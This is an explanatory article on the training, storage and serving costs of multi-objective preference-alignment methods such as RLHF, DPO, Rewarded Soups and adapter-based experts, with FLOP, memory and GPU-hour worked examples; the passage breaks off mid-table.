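# The full computing cost of preference-alignment methods: training, storage and serving compared

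## What the methods add to a model, and how computation is measured

Preference alignment adjusts a language model so that its answers fit what people want from it. A language model first learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). This training gives it knowledge and fluency, but does not make it reliably helpful or ensure that it avoids harm. Alignment methods address this by starting from the trained model, called the base model, and either changing its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) or adding a separate component alongside it.

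The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Wu (2025) describes it in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt with an answer and outputs a score. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model's parameters so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. A reward model can also pick or steer answers while the language model is running, which avoids a training run but adds computation to every request.

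The qualities people want, here called objectives, often conflict. A preference vector gives the weight a user puts on each, for example 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) steered a model between helpfulness and safety and asked it how to hack an entire computer network. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model gave operational advice, which scored 0.91 for helpfulness and 0.18 for safety. Equal weights produced a refusal that pointed to legitimate security resources (0.65 and 0.74), and full weight on safety produced a bare refusal (0.30 and 0.79). If both objectives are weighted equally, the second answer scores 0.70 overall and the other two about 0.55 each.

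None of these answers beats another on both scores. A Pareto front is a set of trade-offs in which no objective can improve without another getting worse, and a steerable system has to reach many points on it. The number of objectives, m, is usually small, but the number of preference vectors to cover, v, can be much larger. Kong and colleagues evaluated most methods at 11 vectors for two objectives and 21 for three. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 preferences across its benchmarks. A method whose computation or storage grows with v can therefore need much more of it than a method whose computation or storage grows with m.

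### What each family adds

The most direct approach, multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), trains a separate model for every preference vector. Rewarded Soups trains one model per objective and averages their weights in the proportions the user wants, which produces a single merged model to generate the answer. HoE (Li and colleagues) and Evolutionary Soups keep separate adapter experts on one frozen base model and use a router to set their shares. Reward-guided decoding runs a second model at each token to steer the choice of the next token towards higher scores. Best-of-n samples n complete answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. MetaAligner uses another model to rewrite the finished answer. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) adds only prompt text at the time of use, because its model is fine-tuned to follow preferences given in the prompt.

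Adapters and routers need a closer definition. An adapter of the LoRA type (low-rank adaptation) is a pair of small matrices attached to a frozen weight matrix. With N experts, a layer that used to compute Wx computes

y = Wx + λ₁B₁A₁x + … + λ_N B_N A_N x

where x is the layer's input and W the frozen matrix. Matrix Aᵢ compresses x to r numbers, r being the rank, and Bᵢ expands them to the size of the layer's output. For a square matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, W holds 16.8 million parameters, and an adapter of rank 64 holds 2 × 4,096 × 64, or about 0.52 million.

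The coefficients λ set how much each expert contributes. In the simplest case, they are the user's preference vector and stay the same for every prompt. Alternatively, a router computes them from the layer's input, so the safety expert can contribute more for a risky prompt than for a harmless one. In HoE, each router layer is a single linear map. Evolutionary Soups runs the same two-layer network, with 1.05 million parameters, at every layer of the model.

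### Three accounts

These additions use resources at different times, so a comparison needs three separate measures. The first is one-off computation, which is done before deployment and doesn't depend on how many requests the system later answers. Its natural units are FLOPs (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) and GPU-hours.

The second measure is storage and memory, counted in parameters or bytes. A rarely used model can stay on disk, where space is cheap, but the parts that produce the next token have to be in the limited fast memory of a graphics processor (GPU).

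Marginal cost is what each additional request adds. FLOPs count the arithmetic operations in that request, and seconds per token measure how long a user waits for each token. Tokens per second can mean either the speed one user sees or the total output of a server, and one can rise while the other falls.

| What the method adds | One-off cost | Storage and memory | Extra work on each request |
|---|---|---|---|
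| A separate model per preference | v training runs | v models | None |
| Merged weights | m training runs | m models or adapters | A merge when the preference changes |
| Adapter experts with a router | Experts, then the router | Base model, adapters, router | Adapters and router, at every token |
| A second model at each token | A reward model | Two models | At least one further model pass per token |
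| Several sampled answers | A reward model | Two models | n answers to write and n to score |
| A rewriting model | The rewriter | Two models | The answer read and written again |
| Words in the prompt | None, or one fine-tuning run | One model | A few more prompt tokens |

A method that adds almost nothing in one column can add the most in another. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged but multiplies its computation on every request, whereas MORLHF requires v training runs and then answers at the speed of the base model. Combining training and serving into one total requires an assumption about traffic. The break-even volume is the number of requests, or of preference vectors, at which two methods have equal totals.

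### From parameters to FLOPs and GPU-hours

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so running a model with P parameters takes about 2P FLOPs per token. Training takes about 6P per token. *CWM* (2025), the report on a code-generation model, explains that the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it needs gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives the total for D training tokens as 6PD.

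The rules go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and their derivation shows where the approximation fails. They count parameters without the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into vectors, since looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic. They also have a second term for attention, the operation by which a token draws on earlier ones:

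FLOPs per token, forward ≈ 2P + 2 × layers × context length × model width

LLaMA-2 7B, an open model that many alignment studies use as their base, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. At a context of 4,096 tokens, the attention term adds about 1.1 billion FLOPs to the 13.5 billion from 2P, or 8%. The two terms would be equal at roughly 50,000 tokens. 2P is close enough for the short prompts and answers of most alignment experiments.

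The 6P rule applies when training updates every weight. When a developer freezes the base model and trains only adapters, the frozen weights need no gradients of their own, and the computation falls towards 4P. A mixture-of-experts base model needs two values of P, the number of parameters active for any one token for estimating arithmetic and the total number for estimating memory. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, list Mixtral 8×7B with 12.9 billion active parameters out of 46.7 billion in total.

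The 2P rule also estimates the computation that added parts need. One adapter expert in Evolutionary Soups has 92.8 million parameters, so it needs about 0.19 billion FLOPs per token, 1.4% of what the base model needs. Its router has few parameters but uses the same ones at all 32 layers, so it needs about 0.07 billion FLOPs per token. A second model as large as the base model adds 100%. The rule does not give the time an adapter adds, which has to be measured.

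Converting FLOPs to GPU-hours requires the processor's peak speed and the fraction of it that the software achieves. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 184,320 GPU-hours for pretraining the 7B model on NVIDIA's A100. With 2 trillion training tokens, the 6P rule gives about 8.1 × 10²² FLOPs. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit FLOPs per second, or about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOPs over the reported hours, so the run achieved about 39% of the peak rate. Dividing the FLOPs by the peak rate would have underestimated the GPU-hours by a factor of about 2.5.

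GPU-hours are comparable only when the processor is the same. Meta's Llama 2 family took 3.3 million A100-hours in all, and *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) gives 7.38 million H100-hours for Scout and Maverick together. That is a little over twice as many hours but about seven times as much available computation, because the H100's peak 16-bit rate is about 3.2 times that of the A100. The same caution applies to alignment papers, since Kong and colleagues, for instance, count hours on the still faster B200.

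### Prefill, decode and the limit set by memory

A language model handles a request in two phases. The first, prefill, processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass. The second, decode, generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires another pass through the model because it depends on the previous one.

During prefill the model also fills its key-value cache. Attention compares each new token with keys and values computed from the earlier tokens. Without a cache the model would have to process the entire text again at every step. The cache stores these keys and values, so that each decode step computes them for one token only. Its size in bytes is

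2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

For LLaMA-2 7B in 16-bit precision, this comes to about 0.52 MB per token, or 2.1 GB at 4,096 tokens, the figure Patel and Singh give. Each request needs a separate cache for every model that processes the text, so a method with two models has to hold and read two caches per request.

Prefill and decode have different hardware bottlenecks. A GPU has to move the weights from its main memory to its arithmetic units before it can use them. In prefill, it loads each weight once and applies it to hundreds or thousands of prompt tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed. In decode for a single user, it has to load each weight again for every token, which leaves most of the arithmetic units idle.

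Prefill and decode differ in arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs per byte moved. With 16-bit weights, decode performs two FLOPs for every two bytes, an intensity of 1, while an H100 can perform nearly 300 FLOPs in the time it takes to load one byte. *FengHuang* (2025), a design study for inference hardware, reports that the Qwen3 model moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per FLOP in decode as in prefill. On two smaller devices, a laptop GPU and an embedded board, *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found that decoding took about ten times as long per token as prefill.

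### A worked example

LLaMA-2 7B has 6.74 billion parameters, so by the 2P rule it needs about 13.5 billion FLOPs per token. In 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so the model is 13.5 GB, and a decode step for one user has to read all of it. The two numbers match by coincidence, because each parameter happens to need two FLOPs and two bytes. With 4-bit weights, the arithmetic would stay about the same, but the reads would shrink to 3.4 GB.

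The shortest possible time per token follows from a division:

time per token ≥ bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth

NVIDIA specifies a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second for the H100 SXM. Reading 13.5 GB at that rate takes 4.0 milliseconds, so one user can receive at most about 250 tokens per second. The arithmetic would take only 0.014 milliseconds at about 990 trillion 16-bit FLOPs per second. NVIDIA's specification table lists 1,979 trillion, but, as Patel and Singh point out, vendors typically quote headline rates for structured sparsity, a pattern of zeros in the weights that lets the chip skip half the work. Ordinary dense models get half the headline rate.

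The division works on any hardware. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) derives the same expression for ordinary processors running 4-bit models. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* applies it to the full 80 GB of an H100's memory and arrives at 24 milliseconds per token. With the bandwidths and dense rates that Patel and Singh list, the example gives the following on four generations of NVIDIA hardware:

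| GPU | Memory bandwidth | Dense 16-bit rate (trillion FLOPs/s) | Time to read 13.5 GB | Time for 13.5 billion FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2.0 TB/s | 312 | 6.7 ms | 0.043 ms |
| H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 990 | 4.0 ms | 0.014 ms |
| H200 | 4.8 TB/s | 990 | 2.8 ms | 0.014 ms |
| B200 | 8.0 TB/s | 2,250 | 1.7 ms | 0.006 ms |

The H200 has the same arithmetic rate as the H100, but its lower limit is 30% shorter, entirely because its memory is faster. All of these are lower limits, and real systems are slower.

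Serving several requests together changes the calculation. The GPU can load each weight once and apply it to one token from every request in the batch. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the time of a step for small batches as

time per step ≥ (batch size × cache per request + bytes of weights) ÷ memory bandwidth

Requests served together share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own cache. The chapter's example is LLaMA-2 13B on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, with 8,192 tokens of context. Going from one request to eight raises the output from 201 to 659 tokens per second, but it also raises each user's wait per token from 5.0 to 12.1 milliseconds. Erdil (2025), in a paper with the same title as Epoch AI's article, treats this trade-off between cost per token and speed as the central choice in running a model at scale.

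As the batch grows, the arithmetic eventually takes longer than loading the weights. How To Scale Your Model puts this crossover at 240 tokens per step on a TPU v5e, and the same calculation gives about 295 for the H100. In prefill, a single prompt of that length is enough to reach it. Decoding requires hundreds of simultaneous requests to reach it, and their caches may not fit in memory.

### When FLOPs and seconds disagree

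The ranking of two methods can reverse when the unit of measurement changes, as this example shows. Suppose that an H100 serves LLaMA-2 7B to one user, with a 200-token prompt and a 300-token answer. One method runs a reward model of the same size once per token, which is the minimum for reward-guided decoding. The other samples eight answers in one batch, and a reward model of the same size then scores all eight in a single pass.

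Best-of-8 does far more arithmetic. The base model writes 2,400 tokens instead of 300, and the reward model reads 4,000 tokens, made up of the eight answers and a copy of the prompt for each. But each read of the weights serves all eight answers, and scoring is prefill, which takes about 0.05 seconds at the peak rate. Reward-guided decoding reads two sets of weights, 27 GB in total, for each of 300 tokens.

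| Method | FLOPs per request | Shortest wait for a single user | GPU time per request in a very large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 6.7 trillion | 1.23 s | 0.02 s |
| Second model at every token | 13.5 trillion | 2.45 s | 0.05 s |
| Best of 8 | 89 trillion | 1.40 s | 0.22 s |

Best-of-8 uses 6.6 times as many FLOPs as the second model, but a single user waits only a little over half as long. The waiting-time estimate somewhat favours best-of-8 because it assumes eight answers of equal length. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2025) notes that the longest answer determines the wait, and therefore treats total computation and waiting time separately.

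The last column shows the ranking on a busy server, where so many requests share the weights that most of the GPU time for each request goes to its own arithmetic and to reading its own caches. Best-of-8 has eight caches, compared with two for the second model, and does more arithmetic, so it takes more than four times as much GPU time. A person running a model on an otherwise idle GPU and a company with a full server could therefore measure the same two methods correctly and disagree about which takes less GPU time.

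## The one-off cost of training

The one-off cost of an alignment method is the compute for one training run multiplied by the number of runs, plus whatever the preparation requires. Published comparisons usually give only the total for all runs. The training algorithm determines the compute per run, while the number of runs depends on how the method handles preference vectors.

### What one run computes

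This example again uses LLaMA-2 7B, with a 200-token prompt and a 300-token answer. One forward pass over these 500 tokens takes 6.7 trillion FLOPs (F below). Updating the model on one text takes a forward and a backward pass, or 3F in total. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, consists only of these updates.

For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same prompt, DPO minimises

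loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

where π is the probability that the model in training, called the policy, gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the reference holds the policy back. The policy runs forward and backward on both answers (6F), and the reference model runs forward on both (2F), which makes 8F per pair. The reference never changes, so a developer who goes through the data several times can store its probabilities after the first pass and pay 6F from then on.

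Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, starts from a prompt without an answer. It involves four models:

- The policy writes an answer, which costs about F with a key-value cache.
- The reward model scores the answer (F).
- The reference model supplies the probabilities for a penalty on drifting too far from the starting model (F).
- The value model predicts the reward to be expected at each token (F), so that training can tell whether the answer did better or worse than expected.

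Updating the policy and the value model then takes 3F each, which brings the total to 10F. PPO often reuses the same answers for several updates. With four updates, the total is 28F.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no value model. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and their average reward replaces the value model's prediction. Each answer takes 6F of compute: one pass (F) each for generation, scoring and the reference model, and 3F for the update. GRPO therefore uses less compute than PPO per answer, but much more per prompt when each group has eight answers.

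Memory follows from the models that training holds at once. With Adam, the standard optimiser, each trained parameter takes about 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. A frozen parameter takes two bytes. If all the models have LLaMA-2 7B's size and every trained model is trained in full, the totals are as follows, without the intermediate results that training also has to store:

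| Training method | Computation | FLOPs | Memory for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, one answer | 3F | 20 trillion | 108 GB |
| DPO, one pair | 8F | 54 trillion | 121 GB |
| PPO, one answer, one update | 10F | 67 trillion | 243 GB |
| PPO, one answer, four updates | 28F | 189 trillion | 243 GB |
| GRPO, eight answers, one update | 48F | 324 trillion | 135 GB |

In practice, the models often differ in size. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, attach small value heads to the policy, so they need no separate value model. They score answers with GPT-2 large, which has about 0.77 billion parameters, and two such reward models add about 0.2F per answer. Kong and colleagues use two 7B reward models for their helpfulness and safety task, which add 2F.

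Using a mixture of experts can multiply the compute needed per preference pair. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) trains several experts, each with its own DPO loss and reference policy. Every expert contributes to the loss on every pair, weighted by how well it explains that pair. With four fully independent experts, a pair takes 32F instead of 8F. Experts that share most of their layers need less compute.

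### The cost of writing answers

DPO can use a fixed dataset, while PPO and GRPO need fresh answers throughout training. The extra computation needed to generate them can be worthwhile. *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary DPO with an online version that samples eight new answers per prompt in every epoch (one pass through the training data). For LLaMA-2 7B, the average rate of unsafe answers was 28.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 25.7% after DPO and 17.1% after online DPO.

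One paper estimates that DPO takes 2.0 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, and online DPO 688.3 times as much. The DPO figure leaves out the reference model, which would raise it to about 2.7. The online DPO figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that the model has no key-value cache, so the paper counts 256 forward passes for each sampled answer. With a cache, an answer takes about as much computation as one pass.

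The factor of 688.3 for online DPO corresponds to 2,065 forward passes, 2,048 of which generate the eight samples. If a cache reduces each sample to one pass, the total falls to 25 passes, or 8.3 times the compute of supervised fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues propose a method that reorders existing pairs and takes 2.1 times the compute of supervised fine-tuning. They report that it uses about 1/300 of the compute of online DPO. If online DPO used a cache, the saving in FLOPs would be about fourfold.

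Generating answers takes a larger share of GPU time than of FLOPs, especially in small batches. If an A100 generates a group of eight answers, each of the 300 decode steps has to read 13.5 GB of weights and about 1.5 GB of cached data, so decoding takes at least 2.2 seconds. Updating the policy on the same answers needs three times as many FLOPs but takes only 0.5 seconds at the A100's peak rate.

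### What adapters save

Training an adapter instead of the full model reduces memory far more than computation. An adapter expert in Kong and colleagues' work has 92.8 million parameters, which take up 1.5 GB at 16 bytes each. Adding the frozen base model brings the total to 15 GB, compared with 108 GB for full training. Adapter training also needs no separate copy of the reference model, because switching the adapter off restores the base model.

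Freezing weights reduces computation only in the backward pass, which skips their gradients, so an update takes about 2F instead of 3F. Generating answers, scoring them and running the reference model require as much computation as before.

| Training method | Full training | With adapters | Reduction in FLOPs | Memory with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 8F | 6F | 25% | 15 GB |
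| PPO, one update | 10F | 8F | 20% | 30 GB |
| PPO, four updates | 28F | 20F | 29% | 30 GB |
| GRPO, eight answers | 48F | 40F | 17% | 28 GB |

The PPO row is calculated with the value model as a second adapter on the same base. The reward model or models built on a separate 7B network use half of the remaining memory in the PPO and GRPO rows. With this setup, a developer can run PPO on one 80 GB GPU instead of at least four.

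### Counting the runs

For each preference vector w, MORLHF runs PPO to maximise

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_m r_m

where r₁ to r_m are the scores for the m objectives. MORLHF therefore needs v runs. MODPO, the corresponding extension of DPO, avoids reinforcement learning but still trains one policy per vector. It first fits reward models for the other objectives, which all the policies can share.

The number of vectors rises quickly with the number of objectives. If users can set weights in k equal steps, the number of possible vectors is

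v = (k + m − 1)! ÷ (k! × (m − 1)!)

Varying the preference weights in steps of 0.1 gives 11 vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Experiments therefore use only a sample of the possible vectors. Lee and colleagues evaluated 13 vectors for three objectives, and Li and colleagues trained MORLHF for only a few main preferences because of the compute it requires.

Rewarded Soups needs m training runs, which produce one expert model per objective. MOD (multi-objective decoding) also needs m runs, but it keeps the experts separate and mixes their next-token predictions. Bone Soups trains m experts too, but on mixed rewards, such as 70% of one objective and 30% of another, and then computes how to merge them for the user's preference vector.

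Three other methods each train a single model that takes the preference as an input. Rewards-in-Context writes a target score for each objective into the prompt. It fine-tunes the model on answers labelled with their scores, then has the model generate new answers and fine-tunes it again on a filtered selection of them. Panacea uses the preference weights as scaling factors inside the adapters of every adapted layer, and draws different preferences from a fixed distribution during training.

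MAESTRO, the method of Lee and colleagues, states the preference in words at the start of the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". PPO then rewards the model according to those weights. During training, MAESTRO shifts the distribution of preferences towards those that the model serves worst. To estimate the shift, it generates eight extra answers for every 64 that PPO uses, an increase of 12.5%, but it needs no second run.

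A single run covers one set of objectives, so adding an objective can require another run. Li and colleagues trained nine Rewards-in-Context models for the combinations of objectives in their experiments. With Rewarded Soups, a developer who adds an objective trains one more expert and keeps the old ones. With MORLHF, the developer needs a new, larger grid of preference vectors.

### Six methods on the same GPU

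Lee and colleagues measured the training cost of six methods for two objectives, harmlessness and helpfulness. All used LLaMA-2-7B with adapters of rank 64 on A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory. The last column divides the reported hours by the number of runs:

| Method | Runs | A100-hours | A100-hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 11 | 101.94 | 9.27 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 18.53 | 9.27 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.78 | at least 9.39 |
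| Rewards-in-Context | 1, in two stages | 20.12 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 1 | 20.37 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 | 8.95 |

A MORLHF run uses the same amount of compute as a Rewarded Soups run, so the two methods differ in total only because MORLHF takes eleven runs and Rewarded Soups takes two. Each MORLHF run needs both reward models, while a Rewarded Soups run trains a single-objective expert and needs only one, but GPT-2 large is so small that the extra scoring adds very little compute.

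Rewards-in-Context and Panacea each train a single model but take longer than Rewarded Soups because they use additional stages or epochs. The number of runs is therefore a reliable guide to training time only when the runs are alike. If each additional expert took another 9.27 hours and the single-model methods' training times stayed the same, Rewarded Soups would take longer than either of them at three objectives, with 27.8 hours. MORLHF would take longer than both single-model methods at the third preference vector.

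MAESTRO uses about 3% less compute than one ordinary PPO run, despite generating extra answers. That gap is too small to credit to the algorithm, since differences in answer length alone could produce it. In this experiment, MAESTRO also had a higher hypervolume, which measures how much of the objective space a set of trade-offs covers. It scored 10.59, compared with 9.48 for Bone Soups, 8.79 for Rewarded Soups, 7.72 for Panacea and 6.60 for Rewards-in-Context. These numbers come from MAESTRO's developers, who had to reimplement Panacea, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

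A FLOP count provides a check on the reported training time. The training set has about 30,000 prompts. Even if every text had 640 tokens (the 512-token limit plus 128 generated tokens), one PPO run with four updates would need about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, which an A100 could do in 2.6 hours at its peak rate. The reported 9.27 hours are at least 3.6 times as long, which fits a run in which much of the time goes to generating answers.

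### Costs outside the table

Lee and colleagues use ready-made reward models, so their GPU-hours exclude reward-model training, the first stage of RLHF. The GPU-hours that *MetaAligner* (2024) reports for MORLHF include seven reward-model training runs and the fine-tuning of the starting model. Two papers can therefore report very different GPU-hours for MORLHF even if their reinforcement learning is identical.

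The public reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness learned from the HH-RLHF dataset, which has about 161,000 pairs of answers. Training a 7B reward model on one pair takes 6F. By a rough estimate that assumes 500 tokens per text and the 39% of peak speed that Meta reached in pretraining LLaMA-2 7B, training both reward models at 7B would take about 15 A100-hours in total. With GPT-2 large, it would take less than two.

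All six methods need these scores, so this stage adds the same amount of compute to each and shrinks the ratios between them. In the published table, MORLHF uses 11.4 times as much compute as MAESTRO. Including the compute for training two new 7B reward models would reduce that ratio to 4.9, or to 9.7 if the reward models were the size of GPT-2 large. MAESTRO would still save about 93 hours in either case.

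GPU-hours do not include the cost of preference data. Deng and colleagues train on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 83,400 entries that 28 people labelled with help from GPT-4. Developers who reuse a public dataset pay nothing for this work, but a company that wants to align a model with its own policies may have to commission new labels.

These figures also omit tuning runs, which can take more compute than the final run. Lee and colleagues tried three learning rates for Panacea. If each trial ran to the end, Panacea took about 61 A100-hours instead of 20.37. Bone Soups has a setting for how strongly its experts mix the rewards, and in Lee and colleagues' tests the trade-offs collapsed at 0.6, the value its original paper recommends. Each other value a developer tries requires a new set of experts, which takes nearly 19 hours to train for two objectives. A method that works with default settings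 avoids these extra runs, but a table of final runs does not show that advantage.

### Experts taken off the shelf

The largest disagreement is over whether to count the training of experts that already exist. Li and colleagues list zero trained models for Rewarded Soups, MOD and their own method, HoE. They list zero trained parameters for the first two and 8 million for HoE, all in the router. Kong and colleagues count the experts' training for all three methods and for Evolutionary Soups. For their two-objective task, this comes to 25 B200-hours, before any router training or evolutionary search.

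HoE obtains its experts without training them itself. It takes a model that someone has already fine-tuned for one objective, subtracts the base model's weights and compresses the difference into an adapter with singular value decomposition, which approximates a large matrix by smaller ones. Li and colleagues, for example, extracted a mathematics expert from a public model by discarding the smallest 40% of the weight differences, keeping the 128 strongest components and rescaling the result. The adapter raised LLaMA-2 7B Chat's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 26% to 68%. This result still depends on the training that produced the public model.

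The number of trained parameters is also a poor measure of the computation in the training that HoE does perform. Training a router with PPO requires generating answers with the whole 7B model and sending gradients back through its frozen layers. An update still takes nearly 2F, about as much as an update to an adapter with many times more parameters. Training only 8 million parameters reduces the memory for their weights, gradients and optimiser data to about 0.13 GB, but most of the computation is still needed.

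There is a good case for leaving the training of existing experts out of the total. A developer who downloads a public model cannot recover or avoid the computing its creators used, so it should not affect the choice between methods. Experts can also serve many projects. Bohne and colleagues make reuse central to their argument. They say that specialised models are becoming more common and that a mixture can adopt them with little or no retraining.

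The argument fails when no suitable expert exists. Merging weights requires experts with the same architecture and starting point, which rules out many public models. There may be no public expert for an objective such as following one company's rules. Li and colleagues list this as their first limitation and note that training such models from scratch can be slow and impractical. Lee and colleagues accordingly count the earlier alignment runs among HoE's dependencies.

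A fair comparison also has to apply the same rule to every method. If public experts are free, so are public reward models and public models trained to follow preferences in the prompt. For a new set of objectives, all of the training counts. Between these cases, the cost can be divided among the projects that use the experts:

cost per project = cost of the experts ÷ number of projects + cost of new training

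By the figures above, training two Rewarded Soups experts takes 18.53 A100-hours, about twice as many as a MAESTRO run. If two projects share the experts, that is 9.27 hours each, still slightly more than MAESTRO's 8.95. With three or more projects, Rewarded Soups takes fewer A100-hours per project, at 6.2 or less, provided that each project would otherwise have needed its own MAESTRO run.

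## Parameters to store and memory to hold them

Papers on alignment use "storage" and "memory" for three different quantities: the disk space for models and adapters, the GPU memory for weights, and the GPU's working memory. Working memory mostly holds key-value caches and grows with the number and length of requests.

How much storage or memory a method appears to need depends on which models a paper counts. MORLHF with 11 preference vectors needs 11 models on disk, or 154 GB if each is a full 16-bit copy of LLaMA-2 7B. A server that handles one preference at a time loads only one of them, so Kong and colleagues list 14 GB of inference memory for MORLHF. They also list 14 GB for Rewarded Soups, because they count only the merged model that answers requests. Lee and colleagues instead describe soup methods as keeping m models in memory, because they include the experts that the server must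 keep available to merge a new model.

### The size of an adapter

For a weight matrix that turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers, matrix A of the adapter has r × d_in parameters and matrix B has d_out × r. Each adapted matrix therefore adds

adapter parameters = r × (d_in + d_out)

compared with d_in × d_out for the matrix itself.

Kong and colleagues attach adapters of rank 64 to the three feed-forward matrices in each of LLaMA-2 7B's 32 layers. These matrices convert between 4,096 and 11,008 numbers, so the calculation is

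64 × (4,096 + 11,008) = 966,656 parameters per matrix

966,656 × 3 × 32 = 92.8 million parameters per expert

At two bytes each, an expert takes 0.19 GB. The base model takes 13.5 GB, which Kong and colleagues round to 14. With one expert per objective, the weights need

14 + 0.19m GB

while m full models need 14m GB. A router adds only 2 MB. Evolutionary Soups keeps up to 40 routers and selects one for each preference, but even 40 of them take less than 0.1 GB.

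Other adapter designs take more memory. In HoE, Li and colleagues adapt every linear layer, and their mathematics expert has rank 128. By the same formula, an expert of this kind for LLaMA-2 7B has 320 million parameters and takes 0.64 GB. The table compares the memory for weights:

| Experts | Rank 64, feed-forward only | Rank 128, all linear layers | Full models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.38 GB | 15.28 GB | 28 GB |
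| 3 | 14.57 GB | 15.92 GB | 42 GB |
| 5 | 14.95 GB | 17.20 GB | 70 GB |
| 12 | 16.28 GB | 21.68 GB | 168 GB |

Twelve full models need at least three 80 GB GPUs, while twelve adapter experts of either design fit on one.

HoE can have more experts than objectives because it also builds experts for mixed preferences, such as equal weight on two objectives. In Li and colleagues' tests with two objectives, three adapters (one for each objective and one for a mixed preference) and one router gave a nearly complete Pareto front.

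Much of the saving comes from the adapter format, which other methods can use too. If MORLHF trains its 11 models as rank-64 adapters on one base model, the adapters and base model together take 16.1 GB instead of 154 GB. Storage still grows with the number of vectors, v, and the 1,001 vectors of a five-objective grid would take about 204 GB even as adapters.

### Merged and unmerged experts

For experts with weights θ₁ to θ_m and preference weights λ₁ to λ_m, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, compute the merged model as

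θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_mθ_m

A system that serves a single preference therefore needs 14 GB of GPU memory for weights, however many experts went into the average.

Users with different preferences need different averages. A server that receives their requests at the same time can handle them in three ways:

- **Keep a merged copy for each preference.** This takes 14 GB per active preference. Five copies would nearly fill an 80 GB GPU before it had cached a single token.
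- **Merge again when the preference changes.** The GPU holds one copy, but requests with other preferences have to wait. With Kong and colleagues' adapters, a new merge reads and rewrites 4.3 billion weights, which takes at least 5 milliseconds on an H100. If the experts are two full models in the computer's main memory, copying them over a link of 64 GB per second takes about 0.4 seconds.
- **Leave the adapters unmerged.** All requests share the base model and the m adapters, and each request brings its own preference weights. This takes 14 + 0.19m GB, at the price of extra work on every token.

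Unmerged adapters give the same answers as the merged model, apart from rounding. The preference weights λᵢ add up to 1, so averaging the experts' full weights gives W + λ₁B₁A₁ + … + λ_mB_mA_m, the same sum that the unmerged adapters compute. This equality requires averaging the products BᵢAᵢ. Averaging the A and B matrices separately produces a different model, because the product of the averages includes terms that pair one expert's B with another's A.

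Merging saves 0.19m GB for one preference, but with two active preferences, unmerged adapters already take about half as much memory as merged copies. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) also argues for keeping adapters unmerged on servers with thousands of them. Merged copies duplicate the base model, and requests that use different copies cannot share a read of the weights. Adding and subtracting adapters while the server is running avoids the duplicates, but the server then cannot serve different adapters at the same time.

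S-LoRA keeps all adapters in the computer's main memory and copies to the GPU only those that current requests use. This suits systems where each request uses one adapter. A router can select any expert at any token, so a routed system has to keep all its experts on the GPU.

### The cache that a second model needs

Kong and colleagues' memory figures cover only the weights, not the cache. LLaMA-2 7B needs 0.52 MB of cache per token, so an adapter expert uses as much memory as 354 cached tokens. A request with a 200-token prompt and a 300-token answer needs 0.26 GB of cache, more than the expert.

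The cache formula closely predicts actual memory use. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) compared the formula with the memory that vLLM, a widely used serving program, reported for a model with 36 layers and 8 key-value heads. vLLM's figures implied 143.98 KiB per token, and the formula gives 144.00.

To estimate how many requests fit on an 80 GB GPU, suppose that the serving software needs 8 GB as workspace. The remaining 72 GB has to hold the weights and the caches:

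requests ≤ (72 GB − weights) ÷ (cache per request × models with their own cache)

For LLaMA-2 7B, this gives:

| Models on the GPU | Weights | Caches per request | Requests of 500 tokens | Requests of 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.5 GB | 1 | 223 | 27 |
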